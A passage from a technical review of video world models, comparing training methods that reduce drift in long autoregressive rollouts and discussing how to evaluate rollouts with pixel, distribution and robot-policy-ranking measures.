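Other results are less clear. In *LIVE*, Huang, Ye and colleagues trained the same network with teacher forcing and with diffusion forcing. On video tours of houses, diffusion forcing gave a higher PSNR over 256 frames (11.5 decibels against 10.6). On video from a game engine, teacher forcing gave a higher PSNR over 400 frames (11.8 against 11.0). All of these scores are low, partly because the rollouts had moved away from the recordings.

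Adding noise to past frames during generation helps even less reliably. In *BAgger*, Po, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured drift in 50-second videos as the image-quality score of the first fifth minus the average over the whole video. For a model trained with diffusion forcing, adding noise to the history increased drift from 7.3 to 12.3 points. Hu and colleagues tested three encoders. Noise made no difference with two of them, but the model using the third collapsed without it.

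Their choice of encoder also affected drift when the training method stayed the same. Over five minutes, a model with an encoder trained from scratch lost 1.7 times as much quality as one whose encoder used a pretrained image network. They suggest that the pretrained features vary smoothly, so a slightly wrong latent still represents a plausible scene.

### Self Forcing: comparing rollouts with a teacher

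Random noise does not look much like a model's own mistakes, which may push every frame in the same direction. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore designed Self Forcing to train on complete rollouts:

1. The model generates a clip from its own frames, using the same few denoising steps that it will use after training.
2. The training program adds noise to the finished clip and gives it to two other networks. One is a frozen teacher that generates all the frames of a clip together. The other is a critic that keeps training on the model's own rollouts.
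3. The teacher estimates how to change the noisy clip to make it more like the teacher's videos. The critic estimates how to make it more like the model's rollouts.
4. The difference between these two directions shows where the model's videos depart from the teacher's. Training changes the model's weights to reduce that difference.

Distribution matching scores a clip on its plausibility rather than its match to a recording, so a rollout that diverges from the recording needs no recorded next frame.

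Passing gradients back through the whole rollout would take too much memory, so Self Forcing keeps them for only one denoising step per frame and blocks them from flowing into earlier frames. The model learns to make a better frame from a flawed history, but it gets no gradient for changing an early frame that caused an error later in the clip.

The method needs a good teacher, which for an interactive world model must be conditioned on actions. Distribution matching also minimises KL(Q ‖ P), which penalises implausible videos but does little to discourage a lack of variety. Po and colleagues found that Self Forcing made sharp but rather static videos. It scored 64.8 for frame quality and 73.9 for motion, while their own method scored 59.4 and 87.6. Self Forcing's frame quality also benefits from a teacher ten times the model's size.

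### Keeping recorded frames as targets

Three other methods train on generated histories without a teacher, and each ensures in its own way that a real frame is a sensible target.

Self-resampling, which Guo, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the generated history close to the recording. It adds noise to the real frames and has the model restore them one after another, so each restored frame contains the model's own mistakes and may pick up others from earlier frames. The model then learns to predict the recorded next frame from the restored frames. In the example of the coloured light, a restored first frame would usually keep its recorded colour because the noise only partly hides it.

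BAgger adapts DAgger to video. Since no expert can supply the frame that should follow a smeared one, Po and colleagues reverse time:

1. Start with a short passage of real video and let the model continue it to five seconds. The quality falls along the way.
2. Play the clip backwards, so that it begins with flawed frames and ends with real ones.
3. Add words such as "in reverse" to the text description and put the clip into the training data.
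4. Retrain the model. It reads the first four of the clip's seven chunks as history and learns to generate the last three.
5. Repeat with rollouts from the new model.

The first round raised image-quality loss from 7.3 to 11.8 points because the model overcorrected and produced washed-out colours. The loss fell to 5.9 after the second round and 3.6 after the third. Drift still appeared over very long rollouts, which the researchers attribute to flawed states that the three rounds did not cover.

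Reversal works for a person walking, since people can walk backwards, but not for a shattering glass. It is also awkward for games, where no key press can reverse a shot. BAgger is a text-to-video method, and Po and colleagues did not test it with actions.

LIVE uses reversal differently. The model reads *p* real frames and generates the rest of a clip of *T* frames. The training program then reverses the generated frames and the camera movements, adds random noise to the frames, and trains the model to recover the original *p* frames. These real frames provide an exact target even if the generated frames show a different room. When *p* equals *T*, the model generates no frames and the method reduces to teacher forcing or diffusion forcing. Training starts with *p* equal to *T* and gradually lowers *p*.

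An ablation in LIVE comes close to testing Huszár's objection on video. Huang, Ye and colleagues removed the return journey and trained the model to match the recording directly from its forward rollouts. These are the PSNR scores on the house tours:

| Training | First 64 frames | First 200 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 16.87 | 11.63 |
| Diffusion forcing | 16.59 | 12.21 |
| Forward rollouts, recorded targets | 13.99 | 11.18 |
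| LIVE | 18.11 | 14.57 |

Training on forward rollouts did worse than training without generated frames. A house tour reveals rooms that the opening frames don't show, so training penalized the model for failing to predict them. LIVE's PSNR also fell as the videos got longer, but its FID stayed near 10 from 32 to 200 frames, which means its frames remained realistic as they diverged from the recording.

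### Five training methods on one robot dataset

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) compares five methods on BAIR, a collection of small videos in which a robot arm pushes objects around a table. All five models had the same 9.2-million-parameter network and trained on 15-frame clips. At test time, each model generated 29 frames from one real frame and the recorded actions, so the second half of the rollout was beyond the training length.

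Their own method, Step Forcing, stays closer to real data than Self Forcing does:

1. Give each frame of a real clip one of four noise levels: a quarter, half, three quarters or all noise.
2. Run the network once. For about half of the frames, chosen at random, use its prediction to remove one step's worth of noise. Leave the other frames, called anchors, unchanged.
3. Run the network again on this mixture and train it to recover the recorded frames. Gradients pass only through this second run.

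The partly denoised frames contain some of the model's mistakes, but all frames come from the recording and still match the recorded actions. The method also processes the whole clip in parallel, so it needs no sequential rollout.

In the table, SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small image patches, and 1 is a perfect match. Lower LPIPS is better. The last column gives the time for one training step.

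| Training | SSIM, frames 1–14 | SSIM, frames 15–29 | LPIPS, frames 1–14 | LPIPS, frames 15–29 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 0.794 | 0.712 | 0.055 | 0.106 | 0.18 |
| Diffusion forcing | 0.766 | 0.686 | 0.069 | 0.112 | 0.09 |
| Self-resampling | 0.789 | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.108 | 1.3 |
| Self Forcing | 0.793 | 0.695 | 0.055 | 0.108 | 2.4 |
| Step Forcing | 0.806 | 0.737 | 0.053 | 0.077 | 0.12 |

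Beyond the training length, self-resampling and Self Forcing did slightly worse than teacher forcing, although their training steps took at least seven times as long. This suggests that training on generated frames is not enough to close the gap. Within the training length, Self Forcing roughly matched teacher forcing, so its SSIM fell further over the rollout. Teacher forcing also beat diffusion forcing on both measures here, unlike in the MIRA comparison, possibly because this version of teacher forcing learned from every frame of the clip.

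Step Forcing degraded less than teacher forcing over the rollout. Its LPIPS rose 46% from the first half to the second, compared with 91% for teacher forcing. Its squared error was 17% lower than teacher forcing's in the first half and 34% lower in the second. But teacher forcing had the best Fréchet Video Distance of the five methods, at 17.7 compared with 19.3 for Step Forcing.

These results don't settle how well the other methods work. Jeon and colleagues implemented all of them, writing self-resampling from its description because no official code was available and adapting Self Forcing from a model over a hundred times larger. The test used 64 clips and ran only 15 frames beyond the training length, which is too short to show the slow colour drift that Self Forcing was meant to prevent.

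Step Forcing's gain may also come partly from the inner loop, which denoises a single frame. The network trains on frames it has partly denoised itself, both as history and as the frame it has to finish, so training also reduces the mismatch between denoising steps. When this partial denoising was removed from training, SSIM fell from 0.806 to 0.700 even within the training length.

Removing the anchors was worse still, with an SSIM of 0.375 beyond the training length. This may simply be because, without anchors, the algorithm removes one step of noise from every frame before the network trains on it, so the network never learns to start from pure noise, where generation begins. Jeon and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that training needs real frames to preserve the effects of actions. The noise explanation is less likely to apply to a larger test on robot video, because that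 model had already trained with diffusion forcing. For the robot's wrist camera, Fréchet Video Distance rose from 231 to 294 without anchors and to 259 without the first denoising run.

### When the history no longer fits the action

Jeon and colleagues argue that training on generated histories can make a model follow actions less closely. Suppose that in a recording, a command moves a gripper from position 10 to 12. If the gripper has lagged to 9 in a rollout, the target is still the recorded frame with the gripper at 12, so the model is trained to predict a movement of 3 for that command. If the gripper has overshot to 11 in another rollout, the same command appears to move it by 1. The model learns from these examples that frames can shift in ways the command didn't specify.

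This affects methods with recorded targets most directly. Self Forcing has no recorded target, but its teacher can correct an action's effect only if it has learned what the action should do. Otherwise, a clip in which the robot does not follow a command may still look plausible.

The BAIR scores do not test obedience separately from picture quality. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fréchet Forcing*, measured it in two interactive models, MiniWorld and LingBot-World 2.0. They continued training each model on clips of 381 frames in several ways. In one test on videos of people exploring places, they let each model run for 3,581 frames and then commanded a turn:

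| Further training | MiniWorld: correct direction | LingBot-World: correct direction | LingBot-World: share of commanded rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 91% | 75% |
| Real histories | 56% | 88% | 56% |
| Self-resampling | 50% | 91% | 58% |
| Distribution matching | 94% | 94% | 60% |
| Fréchet Forcing | 97% | 97% | 79% |

LingBot-World turned less far after self-resampling or distribution matching. But further training on real histories reduced its turns just as much, so generated frames do not explain the reduction. In MiniWorld, distribution matching made the model follow actions much better. The original model's picture had deteriorated badly by the time this was measured, and a model can hardly turn the camera in a scene that is no longer recognizable. Any harm from mismatched actions therefore has to be weighed against the control lost to drift. The test used only 32 starting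 points, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

### Drift after rollout training

The same experiments followed rollouts to frame 4,000, more than ten times the length of the training clips. For MiniWorld on robot video, the Fréchet Video Distances were:

| Further training | Frames 1–253 | 509–1,000 | 1,000–1,800 | 3,000–4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 177 | 721 | 2,013 |
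| Real histories | 44 | 163 | 467 | 1,977 |
| Self-resampling | 45 | 408 | 765 | 1,255 |
| Distribution matching | 91 | 162 | 160 | 166 |
| Fréchet Forcing | 40 | 57 | 61 | 73 |

Self-resampling made almost no difference in the first 253 frames. It then did worse than no further training until about frame 1,800 and better after that, but by then the picture had badly degraded. Distribution matching nearly stopped the decline after the first few hundred frames, but its early frames were worse, so a developer who tested only the first 253 would have rejected it.

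Distribution matching did not work in every case. On the exploration videos, MiniWorld's late frames were 2.8 times as bright as real ones after distribution matching. In LingBot-World, it worsened the Fréchet Video Distance of late frames from 389 to 561. Hou and colleagues used a frozen copy of each model as the teacher, which also drifts and so cannot reliably correct the student's drift. Self Forcing's usual teacher avoids this problem by generating a whole clip at once, but its clips last only a few seconds.

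The ABot-World Team (2026) trained a keyboard-controlled world model with a teacher that covers longer sequences. Even so, *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* states that long-range drift persists after training on rollouts, because it is impractical for a model to read its full history. This explanation comes from the paper's review of earlier work, not from an experiment, but it agrees with the evidence on memory, since training on flawed frames cannot restore the colour of a wall that has left the context window.

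Hou and colleagues' own method needs neither a teacher nor a recording of the later frames. It combines three losses:

- **Following actions.** The model restores noisy past frames, as in self-resampling, and learns to predict the recorded continuation. The last piece of history stays real so that it joins smoothly to the target.
- **Keeping the scene.** The model runs freely from a real start. The loss compares the statistics of its latents with those of real clips, after subtracting the average of the clip it started from. A rollout that becomes steadily darker than its starting clip receives a penalty.
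- **Looking real.** A pretrained image network extracts features from the generated frames, and the loss compares their statistics with those of real frames.

For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the Fréchet distance between generated and real frames is

(μ_generated − μ_real)² + (σ_generated − σ_real)²

The full version also compares the correlations between features. Because the method trains on one Fréchet distance, other Fréchet distances may overstate its benefit. But other kinds of measures also improved. In LingBot-World's late frames, brightness rose from 0.82 to 1.01 times that of real video.

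Removing the loss on recorded continuations, which trains the model on damaged histories, raised MiniWorld's late Fréchet Video Distance on robot video only from 73 to 93, while removing the loss on realistic appearance raised it to 203. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring free rollouts rather than from training on recorded continuations after flawed frames. The method is sensitive to the loss weights, though. On the exploration videos, doubling or halving any one weight reduced the turns from 89% of the commanded rotation to 43% or less.

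### Changing only the history

All these methods change several things at once, including the loss and the amount of training. *Clean Forcing* isolates the effect of a generated history on a single prediction. It takes a chunk from a drifted rollout, adds noise, and has the same model denoise it twice, with a clean history and with a generated one. The difference is

Δ = v(z, clean history) − v(z, generated history)

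Here z is the noisy chunk and v is the direction the network predicts from it. Only the history changes, so Δ is the error it causes.

The experiment then repeats this with different random noise and measures how much of Δ stays the same:

α = ‖mean of Δ‖² / (‖mean of Δ‖² + variance of Δ)

In three text-to-video models, α was between 0.89 and 0.99. At 0.95, the repeatable part of the squared error is 19 times the random part. A given flawed history therefore pushes the next chunk in a nearly fixed direction, which helps explain why errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. Because the push is so consistent, a network can learn to predict and remove it.

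The correction leaves the original model frozen and trains a small add-on with 0.4% as many parameters:

1. Generate rollouts with the model, each paired with a clean clip that has the same opening.
2. Train the add-on so that the prediction from the generated history matches the original model's prediction from the clean history.
3. Generate new rollouts with the add-on switched on, add them to the training data, and continue. A further loss penalises the error that one corrected chunk causes in the next.

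The clean clips can come from the same model, which does not drift when it generates five seconds at once. In 50-second videos, the correction reduced the loss of image quality from 11.3 points to 1.7, or to −0.2 with 40 real clips. In a separately developed model trained with teacher forcing, the loss fell from 12.0 to 2.8.

This is strong evidence that generated history causes much of the drift in these models, and that training can make them less sensitive to it. Rollout training may not be the only way to reduce the drift. On the same prompts, Self Forcing lost 1.1 points, while SkyReels-V2, a model of the same size trained with diffusion forcing, lost 1.0.

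Self Forcing had already reduced the harm from the history. By the same measurement, Δ was about ten times smaller in a Self Forcing model than in the others, and α was only 0.65 to 0.80. Adding the correction raised that model's loss of quality from 1.1 to 8.3 points. When the history does so little harm, a small mistake in the correction can outweigh its benefit.

Videos with less drift also showed less change in the scene. Stronger versions of the correction tended to keep the end of a video closer to its opening, possibly because the clean clips were short and showed little change. Self Forcing, however, combined low drift with more progress through the scene. The main experiments did not use actions, but a weaker correction also reduced drift in two interactive world models, one of which was for driving.

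### Training through the recurrence, or avoiding it

Self Forcing and Fréchet Forcing both truncate the gradient, so they only partly teach a model how an early mistake affects later frames. In the earlier example with y′ = L·y + 0.01, one-step training doesn't change L because y is 0, but training on a rollout can, because y is nonzero after the first step. With L = 1.1, the derivative of the output at step 50 with respect to L is 417 if the gradient passes through every step, but only 10.6 if training treats the output of step 49 as a fixed input. The smaller derivative has the right sign but leaves out the effect of L through the earlier steps.

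Computing the full gradient takes a lot of compute and memory. For 14 frames with four denoising steps each, training has to run the network 56 times in sequence and store, or later recompute, the intermediate results of every run. Long chains of steps also bring back the exploding gradients that teacher forcing avoids. Long training rollouts are much more practical for a robot described by 45 numbers than for video.

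A model can also avoid recursion by predicting a distant state directly from the starting state and the planned actions. Asadi, Misra and colleagues (2019) proposed such a model for planning in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*. The model never takes its own predictions as input, so one-step errors cannot compound. It also suits a planner like LeWorldModel's, which scores each plan only by its final state.

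Direct prediction shifts the difficulty to the data. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 actions, and any set of recordings covers very few of them. A one-step model can combine short pieces of experience into a sequence it has never seen, while a direct model has to learn from complete examples how the pieces combine. A direct model trained on squared error also produces blurry predictions when the future is uncertain.

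Direct prediction is less useful for a game, because the player needs to see every frame before choosing the next action. Predicting each frame separately from the same starting point could produce frames that contradict each other. If a ball could bounce left or right, frame 19 might show it on the left and frame 20 on the right. To prevent this, the model would have to condition frame 20 on frame 19, which means using its own output as input again.

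## Which differences from the real video should count as failure?

A training method can seem to stop drift when judged by one score but fail by another. LIVE's rollouts, for example, diverged from the recordings but kept looking realistic. Researchers judge rollouts by three standards: whether they match the recorded future frame by frame, whether they look like real video, and whether they give the right answer to the person or program using the model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes evaluation as fragmented, with different research communities using different measures.

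The choice of standard also affects how convincing each explanation of drift looks. The recursion for compounding error counts every departure from the recorded path as an error, but many of those departures are harmless if the future is uncertain. The chain-rule argument for one-step training implies only that rollouts will have the same statistics as real videos, not that any single rollout will match its recording.

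### Two rollouts that swap places

Suppose a robot arm pushes a square block 100 pixels across a table into a tray. Each frame is 256 by 256 pixels, and the block is 20 by 20, with a brightness of 0.9 on a background of 0.1. In the recording, the block stops 30 pixels short of the tray's back wall. Friction varies a little from push to push, so in 1 of 20 real pushes the block slides far enough to touch the wall.

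In rollout A, the block slides into the tray and touches the wall. The picture has a faint grain with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about five levels out of 255. In rollout B, the picture is clean but the block never moves, as though the arm had passed just above it.

The block is entirely in the wrong place in both rollouts, so 800 pixels are each wrong by 0.8, which contributes 512 to each rollout's total squared error. The grain adds about 26 to A's total.

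| Standard | Rollout A | Rollout B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR of the last frame | 20.9 decibels | 21.1 decibels | B |
| Image quality | Slightly grainy | Clean | B |
| Is the block in the tray? | Yes (correct) | No (wrong) | A |

B matches the recording more closely and looks better, even though it ignores the push. But doing better by one criterion doesn't guarantee doing better by another. If the user wants to know how often the block hits the back wall, a model that always produced A would give an estimate of 100%, and a model that always produced B would give 0%. The true figure is 5%, so the model that ignores the push is much closer.

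### Distance from the recording

PSNR is a fair test when the starting frames and the actions almost determine what happens next. Otherwise, it gives low scores to plausible predictions that differ from the real video. *Mask2Real-WM* (2026), which studies video models of robot hands, also warns that pixel measures can favour averaged predictions. In its comparison, the model with the best video scores followed commands less closely than a related model.

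A narrower comparison avoids some of these problems. *GroundedDream* (2026) tracks the object the robot is supposed to move in both the generated and the recorded video, and measures the distance between its two positions. In the example above, A's block would be 30 pixels off and B's 100, so A would score better. This measure still penalises A for stopping the block where a real block sometimes stops, and it misses errors in anything other than the tracked object.

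### Sharp videos that ignore the actions

The Fréchet distances FID and FVD compare whole collections of frames or clips, so they do not penalise a plausible alternative future. *GeoSCope* (2026) notes that FID examines frames separately and so cannot detect flicker, while FVD also responds to motion.

Neither measure tests whether each clip follows the actions it was given. Suppose half of the test commands turn a camera left and half turn it right, in otherwise similar scenes. A model that always turned the camera the wrong way would produce nearly the same collection of clips as a perfect model, so the two would have nearly the same FVD.

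In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) chained 324,000 short rollout segments from a competition with more than 100 teams into complete robot episodes. People scored each episode from 0 to 3, mainly on whether it ended in the same success or failure as the real robot's attempt. Higher scores for background and texture stability tended to go with lower human ratings (correlations of −0.45 and −0.42). A completely static video does well on stability even though it ignores every action.

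Their results also support visual scores. As a group, measures of visual fidelity had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, the highest of any group. Part of that agreement comes from the rating scale, which gives an extra point to an episode that looks right as well as ending right. But raters also need a recognisable picture to tell whether the robot succeeded.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) averaged 16 video measures into one score for each of 14 models. The score correlated at 0.825 with human judgements of the videos, but at only 0.360 with success when a model planned a robot's actions. The planning test covered only six models, so the second correlation is very uncertain. The contrast is clearer in individual models. Wan 2.6, a commercial video generator, had the best image quality at 0.68, but scored 0.12 for moving the robot arm along the recorded path. Ctrl-World,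 which receives the robot's actions as input, scored 0.35 for image quality and 0.48 for the path.

*World-in-World* (2025) likewise found that visual quality does not guarantee task success and that controllability matters more. Controllability isn't enough either, because, as *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) notes, a model that responds correctly to controls but generates physically implausible scenes will still mislead a robot that relies on its images.

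### Motion that does not respond to friction

A rollout can follow its commands, look real and still get the physics wrong. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, argue that world models tend to continue a motion from its current position and speed without representing the forces behind it. To test this, they introduced the imagined Kinematic-Consistency Error, or iKCE, which measures how far each predicted state departs from a simple continuation of the state before it:

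iKCE = (1/T) Σ ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − kin(x̂ₜ)‖²

T is the number of steps, x̂ₜ is the predicted state, and kin is the rule for continuing the motion. In their main test, the state is the height z and vertical speed v of a walker's body, and the rule assumes constant speed:

kin(z, v) = (z + vΔt, v), with Δt = 0.025 seconds

A low iKCE is not a sign of quality, because a model that moved everything at constant speed would score exactly 0. A real walk scores higher because every footfall changes the body's speed.

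Schäfer and colleagues applied the measure to DreamerV3, a world model for training agents, on a simulated two-legged walker. This version takes body measurements as input instead of images, so the result doesn't concern video directly. Over 16 steps, the model's average iKCE was 0.0077, compared with 0.000042 in the physics simulator it had learned to imitate, a ratio of about 180. Over 64 steps, the ratio was about 30. They summarise the gap as roughly a hundredfold.

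The gap is hard to interpret. A model that only continued every motion would have a lower iKCE than real physics, whereas this model's is higher. Much of the excess also comes from a jump in the first one or two steps of the rollout. Multiplying the 16-step and 64-step averages by their numbers of steps gives totals of about 0.12 and 0.17, so nearly three quarters of the model's 64-step total had built up by step 16.

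Their argument therefore relies on tests that varied ground friction across 13 settings, from a tenth of the normal level to 1.7 times normal. At a fifth of normal friction, the walker earned less than half its usual reward. A tenfold drop in friction raised iKCE by a factor of about 1.7 in the simulator, but iKCE did not detectably change in the model's rollouts. Two further training runs gave the same result. Noise in the joint readings did raise the model's iKCE, so the measure can respond to a disturbance.

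Missing information could explain this failure. The model received only five observations before it had to predict without new ones. They covered an eighth of a second, less than one cycle of the walk, which may be too short to reveal a slippery floor. The original models had also trained only at normal friction. Schäfer and colleagues trained another model on the whole friction range, and its iKCE stayed flat too, but in that comparison the difference between model and simulator could be due to chance. They propose giving the model the friction value as an input. If its rollouts then changed with friction, the cause would be hidden state rather than an inability to represent forces.

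### Ranking robot policies

Developers who use a world model to test robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions, have a more direct standard. The world model is useful for this purpose if the policies that do better inside it also do better on the real robot. To test a policy inside the model, developers show it generated frames, pass its actions back to the model, and check whether it completes the task.

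Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, compared policies' scores in the model with their scores in reality on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, routing a rope, grasping a mug and sweeping up a pile of pieces. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements in both settings. Across policies, simulated and real scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.99, depending on the task. On three of the tasks, policies tended to score slightly higher in the model than in reality.

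These correlations are high partly because the test included policies saved midway through training. Distinguishing a half-trained policy from a finished one is easier than distinguishing two good ones. The starting arrangements were also typical of the world model's training data. The text describes four kinds of policy, but the plotted results label only two, so the number of policies behind each correlation is unclear.

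Their model also beat four others on every picture measure over 192 steps, with a PSNR of 25.8 decibels compared with 20.8 for the next best. But they did not run the policies in the other four models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model with the best picture scores is also the best for ranking policies.

Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, compared several world models in this way, changing how the encoder learns its latents. An encoder normally learns only to preserve what the decoder needs to reproduce a frame. In one version, it also learns to make the next latent easy to predict from the current latent and the action. In another, it learns to make the action easy to infer from two successive latents. They then trained the same type of diffusion model on each set of latents.

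Three robot policies, OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X, ran inside each world model on 17 tasks, with three attempts from each of ten starting frames per task. A vision-language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged success from three frames of each rollout. Scardecchia and Yang then correlated simulated success rates with real ones across the 51 policy-task pairs.

After 200,000 training updates and with ten denoising steps per rollout frame, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.66 for the two new kinds of latents and 0.61 for ordinary ones. These differences are small. Each figure comes from one training run, and at 100,000 updates the standard error of each correlation was about 0.07 to 0.08. With two denoising steps, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.60 for the new latents but fell to 0.20 for ordinary ones.

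The results at 100,000 updates contain a real case of models swapping rank. All three models in the table use the same type of decoder, and lower is better for the three picture scores:

| Latents | Squared error, in thousandths | FID | FVD | Policy correlation, 10 steps | Policy correlation, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.00 | 17.5 | 36.0 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Easy to infer the action | 13.07 | 11.1 | 33.2 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
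| Easy to predict | 14.28 | 21.5 | 45.6 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The model with easily predicted latents had the worst picture scores but agreed best with the real robot. With two denoising steps, the model with ordinary latents ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order.

A good overall correlation can hide a weak one within a single policy. With ten denoising steps, the model with easily predicted latents had a correlation of only 0.08 across RT-1-X's 17 tasks alone (standard error 0.23). A developer could use this model to compare the three policies, but not to find out which tasks RT-1-X can do. The judge also makes errors. On 48 real episodes, it recognised all 24 successes but mistook six of the 24 failures for successes. At that rate, a policy that always failed would appear to succeed a quarter of the time.

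Correlation also doesn't show whether a model consistently overestimates success rates. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, up from 0.93 before the model trained on examples of failure. That small gain understates the improvement. According to the fitted lines, if a policy's real success rate were 10%, the earlier model would estimate it at 26% and the later one at 19%.

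Ctrl-World's correlation in the same comparison was only 0.33, although Shang and colleagues had found that its results closely tracked a simulator's on other robot tasks. Agreement on one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

### A test protocol

No single score covers all three standards, but six tests together cover most of what a developer needs to know, and some of them help to identify the cause of drift:

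1. Measure the one-step error on real histories. Repeat with more denoising steps and, in a retrained version, with more past frames.
2. Score the same model at every position in a clip twice, once after real frames and once after its own. Include image quality, and continue past the length of the training clips.
3. Measure rollout error at several horizons, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 frames, and compare it with the error from repeating the last real frame.
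4. Generate about 20 rollouts from each start, with the same actions and different random noise.
5. Swap in the actions from another clip, and check whether the motion changes as it should. Do this after both real and generated frames.
6. Check the answers that users need, on more than one task.

The table shows how to read the results:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| More past frames sharply lower the one-step error | Hidden state |
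| More denoising steps remove most of the drift | The sampling procedure |
| Quality falls late in the clip even after real frames | Rollouts longer than the training clips |
| Quality falls only after generated frames | Exposure bias, or small mistakes that grow |
| Samples differ from each other as much as from the recording | Uncertainty about the future |
| All samples shift in the same direction | A systematic fault, not uncertainty |
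| Actions have the wrong effect even after real frames | Missing information or poor training data, not compounding |

Comparing several samples works because, for a perfect model, the recording is like one more sample. In the earlier example of a ball that may go left or right, a perfect model's samples differ from each other as much as they differ from the recording. A model that always sends the ball left is equally far from the recording on average, so PSNR can't distinguish it from the perfect model, but its samples don't differ from each other at all.

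The repeated frame is a useful baseline, but a model that scores worse than it is not necessarily faulty. Even a perfect sampler can score worse when the only moving objects are unpredictable. Uncertainty is a much less likely explanation if a rollout ends up further from its recording than an unrelated real clip would be. To measure changes in appearance, *GeoSCope* divides each rollout into two-second chunks and reports the average change in FVD from one chunk to the next. A model whose video looks bad from the start can have an average change near zero, so developers should also report the first chunk's FVD.

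When Scardecchia and Yang gave the three models in the table above the actions from another clip, squared error rose by 62% to 77%. It rose by only 20% to 23% on unfamiliar robot setups, but the replacement actions there came from the same task and were probably similar to the original ones. Error would not rise if a model ignored its actions, so a large rise shows that the model uses them, but not that it predicts their effects correctly.

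For the task-level check, developers should report the average error in success rates as well as the correlation, because a model can overestimate success rates and still have a high correlation. They can also test individual action sequences. *GroundedDream* uses 284 sequences that succeed in a simulator and 216 that fail, and calculates how often a successful sequence receives a higher score than a failed one, where guessing would give 50%. The task-level check shows whether the model's errors matter to the user, but it cannot distinguish between the four explanations.

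Testing a finished model also can't fully show whether drift comes from exposure bias or from a squared-error loss that gives no extra weight to mistakes that later grow, because both would make predictions worse after generated frames. A developer can compare the two explanations by training two more copies of the model for the same time, one on generated histories with the original loss and the other on real histories with a loss that penalises error growth. If only the copy trained on generated histories drifts less than the original model, exposure bias is the better explanation.
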